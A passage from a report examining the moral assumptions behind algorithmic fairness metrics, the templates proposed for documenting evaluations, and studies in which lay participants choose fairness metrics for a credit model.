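Heidari and colleagues defend the odd-sounding idea that people can deserve a prediction. They point out that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash, because luck separates those who do from those who don't. In another example, students in an online course must wait a year if they fail the oral exam. A model uses each student's study behaviour to predict whether they will pass, so that they can decide when to take it. Students are plausibly responsible for how they studied, so those predicted to pass should be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

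This argument fits loans less well, because a favourable prediction from a bank's model brings the loan, while the prediction in the exam example has no value in itself. Predictive parity also does not count creditworthy people whom the bank refuses. The bank in the mortgage example could match the 83% repayment rate of its experienced borrowers by approving 60 young workers, 50 of whom repay, while refusing 150 others who would have repaid.

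A useful model generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, and Heidari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between moral assumptions. People are held accountable for their outcomes under equalised odds and for their predicted risk under predictive parity. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so they see little moral reason to demand both metrics.

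### Individual fairness

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar decisions, but someone has to define "similar". A bank that compares applicants by credit history has assumed that equal histories indicate equal ability to repay. Friedler and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if the records reflect ability accurately, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get", and fails if the records distort it.

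Applicants with strong records gain from the rule because the bank can't refuse them and approve others like them, while those whose records understate their ability lose. The rule also doesn't specify how differently the bank should treat applicants with very different records, including how steeply loan terms should worsen for those with weaker histories.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important difference is between worldviews, rather than between the individual and group metrics that researchers often contrast. A designer who believes that a given credit score is harder for immigrants to reach can build that into the measure of similarity, for example by treating an immigrant with a score of 650 as similar to a native-born applicant with 680. A designer who thinks the scores are accurate will make no adjustment. Either belief can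 produce an individual rule or a group rule.

A strict version of individual fairness is also impossible for yes-or-no decisions. Friedler and colleagues prove that any model that approves some people and refuses others must give different decisions to two people who are almost identical. With a cut-off score of 600, a bank approves an applicant who scores 600 and refuses one who scores 599. It could avoid this by varying the size of the loan smoothly with the score.

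### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. In the notation used earlier, with X for the applicant's record:

P(D[A ← b] = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D[A ← a] = 1 | X = x, A = a)

In counterfactual fairness, D[A ← b] is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group b. The moral assumption is that group membership should make no difference to a decision, either directly or through its effects on the rest of someone's life. Deleting "sex" from the data falls well short of this, because sex can still affect the decision through education or income.

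Calculating what would have happened requires a causal model of what group membership affects. In Binns's example, the outcome for the single mother depends on this model. If the analyst assumes that being a woman makes single parenthood more likely, then imagining her as a man also lowers her chance of being a single parent, and the bank must remove the effect of that burden from its decision. If the analyst assumes no such link, the bank can refuse her because she is a single parent and still pass the test. Data can support some causal models over others but seldom establish which is right, and some critics doubt that it makes sense to ask what a person would have been like with a different race or sex.

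The causal model can also reintroduce the assumption that groups are equal. Analysts often assume that background traits unaffected by group membership have the same distribution in every group. Under that assumption, a counterfactually fair model approves every group at the same rate and, like demographic parity, does not account for the harm that a default does to the borrower.

### Objections to the opportunity reading

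Later work has adopted these links between metrics and political philosophy. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), for instance, classifies metrics by the version of equality of opportunity behind each one. But the links hold only for particular choices of what people receive and deserve, and the same metric can fit another ideal. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity can also express equality of outcomes.

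Equal rates need not mean equal benefits. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) shows how to convert a gap in a metric into a gap in welfare. For creditworthy applicants, the gap in average benefit is the gap in true positive rates multiplied by what a loan is worth to them. If a loan is worth £1,000 to someone who will repay it, a gap of 10 percentage points costs the worse-off group an average of £100 per creditworthy applicant. If the loan is worth £50,000, the same gap costs them £5,000. For predictive parity, the multiplier is the difference between what a borrower gains from a loan that is repaid and from one that ends in default. If borrowers benefited equally in both cases, the multiplier would be zero and the metric would not measure inequality in their welfare.

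A bank can also equalise rates by treating the better-off group worse, which helps nobody. Heidari and colleagues therefore discuss maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. They tested this with a model that predicted violent crime, using data from 1,994 American communities. When they applied an existing fairness constraint, the gap in errors between majority-white and other neighbourhoods quickly fell to zero, but the average welfare of the disadvantaged group was very low. Their own method produced higher welfare and larger gaps in errors. They invented the welfare formulas for the demonstration, so the result shows that a fairness constraint can hurt the people it is meant to help, but not how often this happens.

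Relational egalitarians, who think equality concerns how people treat one another, raise a more basic objection. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that turning fairness into a pattern of distribution makes it meaningless. A bank might approve applicants from every group at the same rate but interrogate only immigrants about their honesty. A relational egalitarian would call that unfair, but none of the metrics above would detect it.

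### The values in a subtraction or a division

After choosing a metric, an analyst still has to decide how to compare the groups' rates. The table applies a ratio rule and a difference rule to three pairs of approval rates. The ratio rule is the four-fifths threshold, and the difference rule's limit of 5 percentage points is only an illustration.

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of at least 0.8? | Difference of at most 5 points? |
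|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 82% and 92% | 10 points | 0.89 | Yes | No |
| 30% and 40% | 10 points | 0.75 | No | No |

The two rules flag opposite cases in the first two rows. The last row comes from an example in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), in which an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women. That row has the same 10-point gap as the row above, but the ratio rule gives a different result.

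Neither calculation is more correct. Someone who thinks it is wrong for people to have worse odds than others will prefer the ratio, while someone more concerned with how many people lose out will prefer the difference. In the second row, the worse-off group misses out on ten times as many loans per thousand applicants as in the first.

The ratio rule gives the opposite result in each of the first two rows if we count refusals instead of approvals, a switch that Watkins and colleagues warn about. The ratios become 0.99 and 0.44, while the differences remain 1 and 10 percentage points.

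Software can hide these choices. The bias-detection package *fairmodels* (2021) applies the four-fifths rule to every metric by default, although regulators wrote the rule for selection rates. Its developers call the rule a good guideline but advise users to consider whether their own case needs a different standard. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) uses the same symbol for the tolerance in its ratio and difference rules. The four-fifths rule sets the ratio tolerance at 20%. An auditor who applied that figure to the difference rule would pass a bank that approved 1% of one group and 20% of another, because the gap is only 19 percentage points.

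Fixed thresholds are unreliable for small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones, so Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size. These tests account for chance better, but someone must still choose a significance level, which sets how often the test will flag a fair system as unfair.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports differences and, where available, ratios. It also cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring records to give the groups equal base rates. Standard measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%, so whether the disparity appeared depended on the data used.

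### Hidden assumptions in fairness research

Machine-learning researchers state the assumptions behind a mathematical proof because the result may not hold without them. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argues that normative assumptions also limit when a result holds, and that fairness researchers often leave them unstated. The paper examines two examples.

Srivastava and colleagues presented their work as descriptive, but they recommended choosing whichever metric best matches people's idea of fairness in a given setting. Cooper objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. The American dispute over affirmative action, which aims to admit and hire more people from marginalised groups, suggests that people don't broadly agree about fairness.

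The other example, by Dutta and colleagues, concerned the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They showed that with ideal data a model could maximize both. They attributed the trade-off in real data to records that distinguish good candidates from bad ones less clearly in disadvantaged groups, and proposed collecting more information about those groups. Cooper replies that data collection is often a form of surveillance, which already falls more heavily on groups such as Black Americans and immigrants. A remedy meant to treat them more fairly would increase that surveillance without collecting more data about the privileged group. Cooper allows that the extra collection might be more tolerable in health care than in mortgage lending.

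Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, extend the criticism to other work on the trade-off. They identify four common assumptions:

- Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed. Researchers often discuss the "cost of fairness" and seldom the cost of accuracy, so fairness has to justify itself and accuracy does not.
- Strict equality can represent fairness. Affirmative action deliberately departs from identical treatment to correct past inequity, which a parity metric cannot take into account.
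- Researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without considering history.
- Collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. One team did include the cost of each piece of information in its model but gave it the same value for everyone, although disclosing their gender identity can cost transgender people far more than others.

The assumption about history leads to the most serious contradiction. Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often predictions match recorded labels. Cooper and Abrams give the example of redlining, in which American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. If the data label those applicants as likely defaulters, a model that rightly approves them will appear less accurate. The measured trade-off is then between fairness and agreement with labels shaped by past unfairness. Some researchers acknowledge that labels are biased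 but still evaluate their models as if the labels were correct.

This argument is strongest when the labels come from past decisions. A lender that trains its model on actual repayments does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its problem is missing data more than false labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues, writing about business, also conclude that assuming a trade-off is often mistaken or short-sighted.

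Cooper and Abrams find another contradiction in a study of bail decisions. The researchers wanted to help policymakers but assumed they would prefer the rule with the greatest immediate benefit. The researchers could therefore ignore whether detaining someone makes a later arrest more likely, the sort of long-term effect policymakers need to consider.

Both critiques rely on selected papers, and neither measures how common these assumptions are across the field. Both recommend that researchers state their normative assumptions and vary them to see whether the conclusions still hold. For example, researchers could add a limit on surveillance to Dutta and colleagues' proposal and ask how much fairness they can gain within that limit, perhaps by collecting a few useful facts instead of everything available.

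Researchers need to state their assumptions because reviewers can't examine them otherwise. The 2020 paper does not discuss whether stating them is enough. Cooper and Abrams say it is not, because a clear assumption can still lead to unfair results. They think researchers who spell out what the trade-off assumes may reasonably conclude that its harms outweigh its benefits and abandon it. If a bank disclosed that it measures accuracy against records shaped by redlining, readers would know not to trust the score, but the bank would still need better records or another way to judge its model.

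## What do the proposed templates ask authors to record?

At least eight published templates can be used to disclose the assumptions behind a fairness metric. Some document a single metric, and others document the reasoning that led to it. Most of the newer ones cover a whole evaluation, and one covers the causal argument behind a fairness claim. Most have space for technical limits, but only three explicitly call for a value judgement.

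### Describing one metric

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publishes metric cards for the metrics in its Evaluate software library. Authors describe the metric and the task it suits, list its inputs, give code examples and quote scores from well-known papers. They also state the range of possible scores, which scores are good, and any "limitations and bias". According to the card for accuracy, the metric can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 95% of a bank's borrowers repay, for example, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate. The template documents a metric as software, so it has no entry for the reasons to choose it.

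The card that Gipiškis and Kurasova published in May 2026 comes closer to a provenance sheet. It covers metrics for explainable AI, or XAI, which score explanations of a model's decisions. Their reading of eleven surveys suggested that researchers introduce these metrics without saying which quality they measure, and rarely acknowledge that two metrics disagree. The card has twelve entries in four parts:

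- Identity: the metric's name, the properties it targets, and whether the evidence comes from a computational test, a study with users or experts in a real setting.
- Scope and context: the models and data for which results hold, and every assumption the metric needs.
- Implementation and validation: available code, validation evidence, gaming risk and known failure cases.
- Relationships and limitations: related metrics, how to handle disagreement between them, and contexts in which nobody should use the metric.

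The completed example is for Deletion AUC, a metric that tests whether the features an explanation identifies as important actually affect the model's output. Suppose an explanation highlights certain pixels as the reason a model labeled a photograph "dog." An evaluator removes those pixels, most important first, and plots how the model's confidence in that label changes. If the explanation is right, confidence should fall quickly.

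Under "gaming risk", authors describe how someone could get a good score without improving the quality the metric targets. For example, an explanation method could score well on Deletion AUC by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The unnatural image would lower the model's confidence even if those pixels had not mattered to its original decision.

Under disagreement handling, authors state which property takes priority when metrics conflict, and why. The example compares Deletion AUC, which removes features, with Insertion AUC, which adds them. Deletion AUC takes priority when users strictly need to know which features the model cannot work without, as in a safety audit.

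A bank could use both entries for a fairness metric. Under gaming risk, it could note that discouraging women with weak credit records from applying would raise its approval ratio. Under disagreement handling, it could say whether demographic parity or equalised odds takes priority for its loans, and give a reason. That reason would usually be a value judgement, but the template does not describe it as one and has no prompt for recording who made it. The template's other examples of assumptions are technical, such as that features are independent.

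The template has no entry for a metric's range or direction, both of which a Hugging Face card would give. The filled card describes a gamed result as a "high" score, but a good explanation gets a low number, because the area under the curve is small when confidence falls quickly, so "high" must mean "good" here.

### Explaining the choice of metric

Two older proposals concentrate on why a team chose its definition of fairness. One is the Fairness Position Statement, which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, introduced in a 2019 guide for the public sector, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*. After choosing its fairness criteria, a team explains them in a short, non-technical statement and publishes it so that affected people can review it. A bank might write that people who can repay should have the same chance of a loan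 whatever their sex, and that it therefore compares true positive rates. The statement would be more useful if teams also had to list the criteria they rejected.

Ruf and Detyniecki's Fairness Compass is a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric, and the answers given along the way record the reasoning behind the choice. Its questions include whether a policy calls for affirmative action, whether groups have equal base rates, and which kind of error matters more. Each answer narrows the options until one metric remains. A lender that trusts its repayment records and worries most about refusing creditworthy applicants would arrive at a metric such as equal opportunity, and could publish its path through the tree as the justification.

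Critics can dispute a specific answer in a published path. They could object, for instance, that the bank's repayment records are unreliable, which would put the bank on a different branch. But the path does not show who answered the questions or whether anyone on the team disagreed. It also makes the final choice look more automatic than it was, because the team had to use judgement to answer the questions.

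### Documenting an evaluation

Bordes and colleagues at Meta released Eval Factsheets in December 2025 as a form for documenting any AI evaluation. Its 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, fall into five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it assesses, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. The paper does not list the questions, but its three completed factsheets show what most of them cover.

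One factsheet documents ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled images. The limitations it lists include an estimated 5% error rate in the labels and a bias towards Western contexts, and it warns against using ImageNet to assess fairness. Another documents HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and notes that models may have been trained on the problems because they are public. The third covers MT-Bench, which uses one language model to judge conversations with others. It records that the judge's verdicts match human preferences 80% of the time and that the judge favours certain styles.

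In the example factsheets, the entry for baseline models is empty for ImageNet, and the entries for size and data splits are empty for HumanEval, although the HumanEval factsheet includes the number of problems under limitations. None of the three examples has a separate entry for the metric. The ImageNet factsheet mentions "top-5 accuracy" only in a note about how well people perform.

Bordes and colleagues ask authors to identify the organisation responsible, so that readers can consider possible conflicts of interest, and to state whether the evaluation is for development, model selection, deployment or research. These entries give some idea of whose needs shaped the evaluation. However, the completed factsheets do not record any normative assumptions or whom the developers consulted. Bordes and colleagues list fairness among 14 properties that an evaluation might assess and define it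 as equitable performance across groups, which leaves open what counts as equitable.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, designed Fairness Cards for generative models, which produce text, images or other content. They argue that developers cannot compare fairness results for these models because small choices, such as the wording of a prompt, change the outcome. A card has eight mandatory fields:

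- Model and system: the version, and how the product differs from the underlying model.
- Intended use: target users, high-risk settings and uses that are out of scope.
- Fairness scope and harm model: which harms the evaluation covers, and whose perspective defines harm.
- Protected attributes: which groups the team compared and why, including at least pairwise combinations such as sex with religion.
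- Evaluation protocol: prompts, sampling settings, and whether refusals to answer count in the results.
- Metrics and decision rules: the scoring method, with a justification for any pass mark that the team did not fix in advance.
- Mitigations and trade-offs: what the developers changed, what it cost and what new problems it might cause.
- Governance and monitoring: how the team will check fairness after release and revise the card.

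Among the mandatory fields in these newer templates, the clearest request for a value disclosure is the question of whose perspective defines harm. Neither of the paper's two completed cards includes an answer. The more detailed card documents an audit of a small language model, in which the verdict changed with the style of prompt. It explains how the researchers counted stereotypes and why they set the alarm threshold at 5%, a level they call deliberately lenient. Its harm section lists the harms the audit covered and excluded, but doesn't state whose view of harm the audit used.

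The other card, for an invented commercial chatbot called ToyChat, has the same omission. It also lacks the entries on mitigations and monitoring that the paper requires for commercial systems. If a template's designers leave its value question out of their own examples, busier authors will probably leave it out too.

Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the cards by picking flattering prompts, and that a card cannot settle disagreement about which harms matter. They also say that the cards do not directly address fairness in decisions about jobs or credit, so a lender would have to adapt the format. They compare the cards with earlier documents, including model cards and several records of data and experiments, and conclude that none treats the evaluation protocol as a separate thing to document. The comparison omits Eval Factsheets, which do this for evaluations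 in general.

### Documenting a causal claim

Some fairness claims depend on an explanation of how a disparity arose. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) worry that such explanations lose their qualifications as they pass from analysts to managers. An analyst may report that one causal model showed no path from race to income, and the finding may later appear in a compliance report as a statement that race does not affect income. They propose Causal Cards to keep the conditions attached to the claim.

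A Causal Card has six parts. Analysts state the decision and the exact fairness claim, then the causal model or models behind that claim. They list the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion, and say whether it holds under plausible alternatives. They classify the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The last part records what the institution did or should do in response, which may include declining to say whether a system is fair.

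The filled card uses the UCI Adult dataset, a standard set of American records with which researchers predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The team applied three methods that infer causal structure from data, and the results differed:

| Method | Paths to income from the highlighted attributes |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct path from sex, and several indirect ones through variables such as marital status and working hours |
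| GES | A direct path from sex, and none from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status only; other relationships unresolved |

Zanna and colleagues therefore classify the claim on the card as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against drawing a firm conclusion about discrimination from one method. They also list influences missing from the data, including inherited wealth and unequal access to education. They do not treat the three methods as equally credible, and they offer the example only as an illustration.

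One assumption that analysts must disclose is which causal paths are permissible, a normative judgment that no dataset could settle. For example, a bank might accept that sex affects loan decisions through income but not through marital status. The filled card does not specify which paths are permissible. It notes that variables such as occupation and marital status are open to different causal or normative interpretations, but does not describe them or choose between them.

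Zanna and colleagues think that judgements about permissible paths may need input from affected people, domain experts and lawyers, but the card has no entry for whether anyone obtained that input. They have not tested how analysts or decision-makers would use the card.

### Evaluation Cards: the review and the checklist

Reuel and colleagues think asking evaluators to fill in another form is unlikely to work, because it duplicates effort and people have seldom adopted such forms. Their Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, consist of a long checklist of what a good evaluation report should contain and a public website that assembles records automatically from existing sources. The checklist has the most thorough questions about values of any of the eight proposals, but the website omits them.

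The checklist began with a systematic review. The team started with 748 candidate sources and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed ways to conduct or report AI evaluations. Reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and coded each by its purpose and the stage of work it concerned. About 78% aimed at transparency and accountability, and 9% at fairness. The team then combined the recommendations with seven existing frameworks and expert feedback into a five-part checklist covering design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication.

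Of the 52 papers the checklist draws on, 38 addressed developers and only one addressed users of AI systems. Half came from the United States, and only one had a corresponding author in the Southern Hemisphere.

The design part of the checklist opens with stakeholders. Authors should state:

- who built the evaluation and who ran it;
- who else its results affect, directly or indirectly;
- whom the developers consulted, and what expertise informed their choices;
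- any normative assumptions, meaning ethical or safety assumptions behind the choice of test items, metrics or decision rules;
- the position from which the designers worked. This "positionality statement" covers the social and cultural setting that could have affected their choices, and any political or ideological commitments that others might need to know about.

Authors using the checklist should also record why a metric suits the decision at hand and which alternatives they considered. They should explain how they weighted different errors, or state that they did not weight them, and list which uses of the results to avoid. For a bank's approval ratio, these answers would make up most of a provenance sheet.

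The team also interviewed 12 people who use evaluation results. All of them worked in model development, evaluation or policy, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The interviews therefore show what professionals want from a report, but little about what someone refused a loan would want. The paper's abstract gives different figures from its body: 10 interviews and 101,843 evaluation results, rather than 12 and 101,955. This report uses the body's figures, which match the appendix's list of interviewees and its description of the data, although two other passages in the appendix refer to ten interviews.

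### What the platform keeps

A language model writes the website's description of each benchmark, or standard test, from the benchmark's paper and online repositories, and software checks the description for factual errors. The website takes the results, and the settings that produced them, from a community repository called Every Eval Ever. It takes facts about the models, such as their release dates, from public catalogues.

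The website then traces each score to the exact test behind it. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH", for example, turns out to refer to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, in results from the firm Artificial Analysis. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Four indicators accompany the scores:

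- Reproducibility shows whether a record includes the settings someone would need to repeat the test.
- Completeness is the share of 28 fields that the website could fill for a benchmark.
- Provenance identifies whether the developer or an outside party reported the score, and lists risks associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability shows whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters.

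The paper's appendix lists the fields that the website takes from the benchmark descriptions and the results repository. None is for normative assumptions, affected stakeholders or a positionality statement. The closest are "audience", which names the benchmark's intended users, "limitations", which can include known biases, and a field for the evaluator's relationship to the model, but none of these would show whom the results affect or what the designers considered acceptable. A statement about values could reach the website only if the language model put it in a field meant for something else.

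Reuel and colleagues say they included only items likely to appear in published material, because fields that evaluators had to fill in by hand would discourage adoption. This approach is sensible for building a large database but works badly for value disclosures. Few published evaluations contain them, so an automatic system finds little to collect, and without a field for them it cannot record that they are missing.

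The completeness score also doesn't show whether developers have disclosed their value judgements, since a benchmark's record could fill all 28 fields without disclosing one. The record for MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fills 26 fields, or 93%. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score as proof of a good evaluation, and they give no grades or pass marks. They also acknowledge that their fields reflect choices about what a complete evaluation is, and that the literature behind those choices overrepresents English-language work and the largest models.

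### What the audit found

By June 2026 the website covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The team used it to audit how the field reports its evaluations and found the reporting poor.

The reproducibility test covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one necessary setting. Most tests need only two settings, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The length limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also need a plan and a set of limits, and all of these tests lacked both.

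For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators. These figures cover only what reached the website's sources, so a developer may have published its settings in a document that nobody has added to the repository. The test also ignores the random seed and the hardware, so a record that passes may not be enough to repeat the result.

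The median completeness of documentation was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This figure is better evidence of how little structured documentation the website could find than of how little benchmark authors write. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description, and these descriptions supply much of the information that the score counts. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a description score 93% and the rest score 11%. Two-thirds of all benchmarks have no description, so the median falls among them. A benchmark whose authors had documented it thoroughly could still score about 11% if the system had not yet processed it.

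Independent checks were rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported them.

Some of this disagreement may come from the website itself, which has to match different names for the same test. In a check of 200 benchmark names, it was right 77.4% of the time. When it merges two different tests, it can create a false disagreement. The paper's figures for MMLU-Pro are also inconsistent. The text gives six models whose scores diverge between organisations, while a screenshot of the website shows 82 of 172. The finding that most results omit basic settings is much more reliable than any estimate of how often evaluators contradict one another.

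A bank could use the checklist for its credit model, but it could not yet add its approval rates to the database because the website covers only language models.

### The templates compared

The table lists what each template asks authors to record, whether or not its completed examples follow it. Evaluation Cards have two rows because the checklist and the website differ so much. The Eval Factsheets entries rely on the published categories and completed examples.

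| Template | What is measured | Limitations | Normative assumptions | Stakeholders consulted | Values omitted | Handling of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metric card | Description, inputs, range and which scores are good | Yes, with biases | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Fairness Position Statement | The chosen fairness criteria, in plain language | No entry | Partly, in explaining the criteria | No entry, but affected people can review the statement | No entry | No entry |
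| Fairness Compass | The metric at the end of the path | No entry | Partly, through answers on policy and errors | No entry | No entry | The path leads to one metric and gives reasons |
| Eval Factsheets | Capabilities, properties, data and scoring procedure | Yes | No entry | No entry | No entry | Similar benchmarks and differences from them |
| XAI Evaluation Card | Target property and type of evidence | Yes, with failure cases and gaming risk | Partly, in setting priorities between properties | No entry | No entry | Yes: which property takes priority, and why |
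| Evaluation Cards: checklist | The quality tested, the metric and the claim it supports | Yes | Yes, with a positionality statement | Yes, and who is affected | No entry | Partly: alternatives considered and weighting of errors |
| Evaluation Cards: website | Benchmark description, metric and score | Yes | No entry | No entry | No entry | Flags differing scores on one metric, not conflicts between metrics |
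| Fairness Cards | Harms, groups, protocol and metrics | Partly: out-of-scope uses and effects of restricted data | Yes: whose perspective defines harm | No entry | No entry | Trade-offs between fairness and usefulness |
| Causal Cards | A specific causal claim about fairness | Yes, with missing causes | Yes: which causal paths are permissible | No entry | No entry | Disagreement between causal models or about paths |

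None of the templates prompts authors to record which values a metric leaves out, though several prompt them to record other kinds of omissions. A Causal Card lists causes missing from the data, and the completed Fairness Cards list excluded harms. A bank could complete either card accurately without mentioning that its approval ratio gives no weight to the harm of an unaffordable loan.

The templates also do not ask authors to record disagreement among people. The XAI card covers conflict between metrics, and the Causal Card covers conflict between models or interpretations. Neither has a place to record that the credit-risk team wanted one metric, a consumer group wanted another, and the bank's managers sided with the credit-risk team. Only the Evaluation Cards checklist asks whom the developers consulted, and an author could answer by naming the consumer group without reporting what it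 said.

A lender that wanted a full provenance sheet today would have to assemble one. It could take the range of scores from the Hugging Face card, gaming risk and disagreement handling from the XAI card, and the stakeholder questions from the Evaluation Cards checklist, but it would have to write its own entry on omitted values.

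## How can a document record whose values a metric reflects and whose it omits?

An analyst working alone can fill in most of a provenance sheet. For example, a metric's range and some of its moral assumptions follow from its formula. The entry on omitted values is harder. A bank's credit-risk team can't learn from the formula what applicants would have wanted the bank to count. A positionality statement doesn't provide this information either, because it describes only the team's own position.

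Guessing also works badly. Researchers who test fairness methods on a well-known set of German credit records usually check for bias by age, gender and foreign-worker status. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave the same records to people without AI training. Of the 26 whose answers they analysed, 15 also wanted to check whether the model treated applicants who had left a telephone number differently from those who hadn't. A bank's analysts would be unlikely to add that check unprompted.

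### Checking a metric against a list of values

A team can find some of the gaps before it consults anyone. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) took eleven values from AI ethics principles published by governments, companies, civil-society groups and others. They broke each value into criteria and matched the criteria with signs that an assessor can look for, which may be numbers, working practices or documents. Privacy, for example, has six criteria, including consent and the right to erase one's data. Its signs include a written declaration of consent and a form for objecting to data collection. Their appendix divides fairness into eight criteria, including demographic parity, equalised odds and the fairness of the decision-making process.

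The eleven values are arranged in a circle, following Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance lie opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest lie opposite contestability, human control and human agency, which protect the person subject to a decision.

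Yurrita and colleagues imagine a team whose model accepts or refuses life insurance applications using medical and family history. The team wants applicants to understand its decisions but also wants to keep medical data confidential. These goals can conflict because some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which would expose those people's records. Yurrita and colleagues would have developers settle this with outside auditors, medical and insurance experts, and people who are subject to the decisions, and would give each group information in a form it can use. Developers might explore a software tool that shows which changes to an application would reverse the result, while applicants would get plain answers to questions such as "why" and "why not".

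For a provenance sheet, the circle is most useful as a prompt. A bank could check its approval ratio against each value on the circle and record that the ratio reflects one reading of fairness and omits contestability, such as a refused woman's ability to challenge the decision. But the circle cannot show which omissions matter to the bank's applicants, because its values come from documents that institutions wrote. Yurrita and colleagues do not claim that these values are universal, and they say that the framework still needs testing in different settings.

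Their catalogue of ways to communicate each value also shows that a bank would have been poorly equipped to hold this conversation. Among methods available up to January 2022, it lists eight for conveying fairness to developers and one for conveying it to the people subject to decisions.

### Choosing from eight metrics

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, put the question to potential applicants themselves. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI, aged 18 to 47, and showed them a model that rates credit as good or bad. EARN stands for the four steps of the process:

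- Explain. Each participant spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool. The tool presented eight metrics through definitions, charts and individual cases, and participants could change a prediction and see how the fairness scores moved.
- Ask. During the same hour, participants named their three preferred metrics in order, said how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gave their reasons.
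- Review. Participants then met in teams and went over the definitions together, so that everyone was arguing about the same thing.
- Negotiate. Each team had to select or define a metric that all its members could accept. The researchers stayed out of the argument.

The researchers put people with similar preferences in different teams, to make sure there was something to negotiate.

Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first. This form of demographic parity compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as job or savings. Six put counterfactual fairness first. Five chose consistency, which checks whether the model treats an applicant the same way as the five most similar people in the data. Two participants could not separate counterfactual fairness from consistency, so both metrics count as their first choice. Nobody ranked demographic parity, the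 metric in the bank's announcement, first, though two people ranked it third.

The participants' reasons would help someone writing a sheet more than their rankings would. One supporter of conditional statistical parity argued that comparing people with different types of job brings another kind of discrimination into the calculation. Another participant objected that age can affect credit history and employment, so it isn't fair to compare only people who match on those factors. Theories of justice disagree on much the same question. These two participants reached it within an hour, and a sheet could reproduce the ordinary language they used.

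The three teams negotiated in different ways. The first team voted, dropped the least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. A supporter of counterfactual fairness disliked that two people with the same income might get different decisions to equalize group rates. An opponent thought it would be selfish to choose a metric for individuals and neglect equity between groups. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and to apply counterfactual fairness when someone complained about a decision.

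Members of the second team each presented their favourites, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only unanimous decisions. They eventually adopted conditional statistical parity, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency. The third team held a debate in which a few members did much of the talking, and ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

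All three teams therefore reached a consensus, but the instructions encouraged them to do so by combining metrics. The researchers had told the teams that every member must approve the result, and the easiest way to win over a dissenter is to add the dissenter's metric. Nobody tested whether a model could satisfy the combined metrics, and Luo and colleagues accept that metrics may conflict once developers try to meet them. If a bank recorded only the first team's final agreement, readers would not learn that half the team had wanted something else.

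### Writing criteria from scratch

Participants in *EARN Fairness* could express their values only through the eight metrics offered. *I think this is fair*, by largely the same researchers, loosened that restriction. It also used the German credit records, in individual sessions of nearly two hours with 30 people. Participants chose which of the 20 features in the records mattered for fairness and ranked them. They then matched each feature with one of the eight metrics or their own definition, set the most unfairness they would accept, and reconsidered their ranking.

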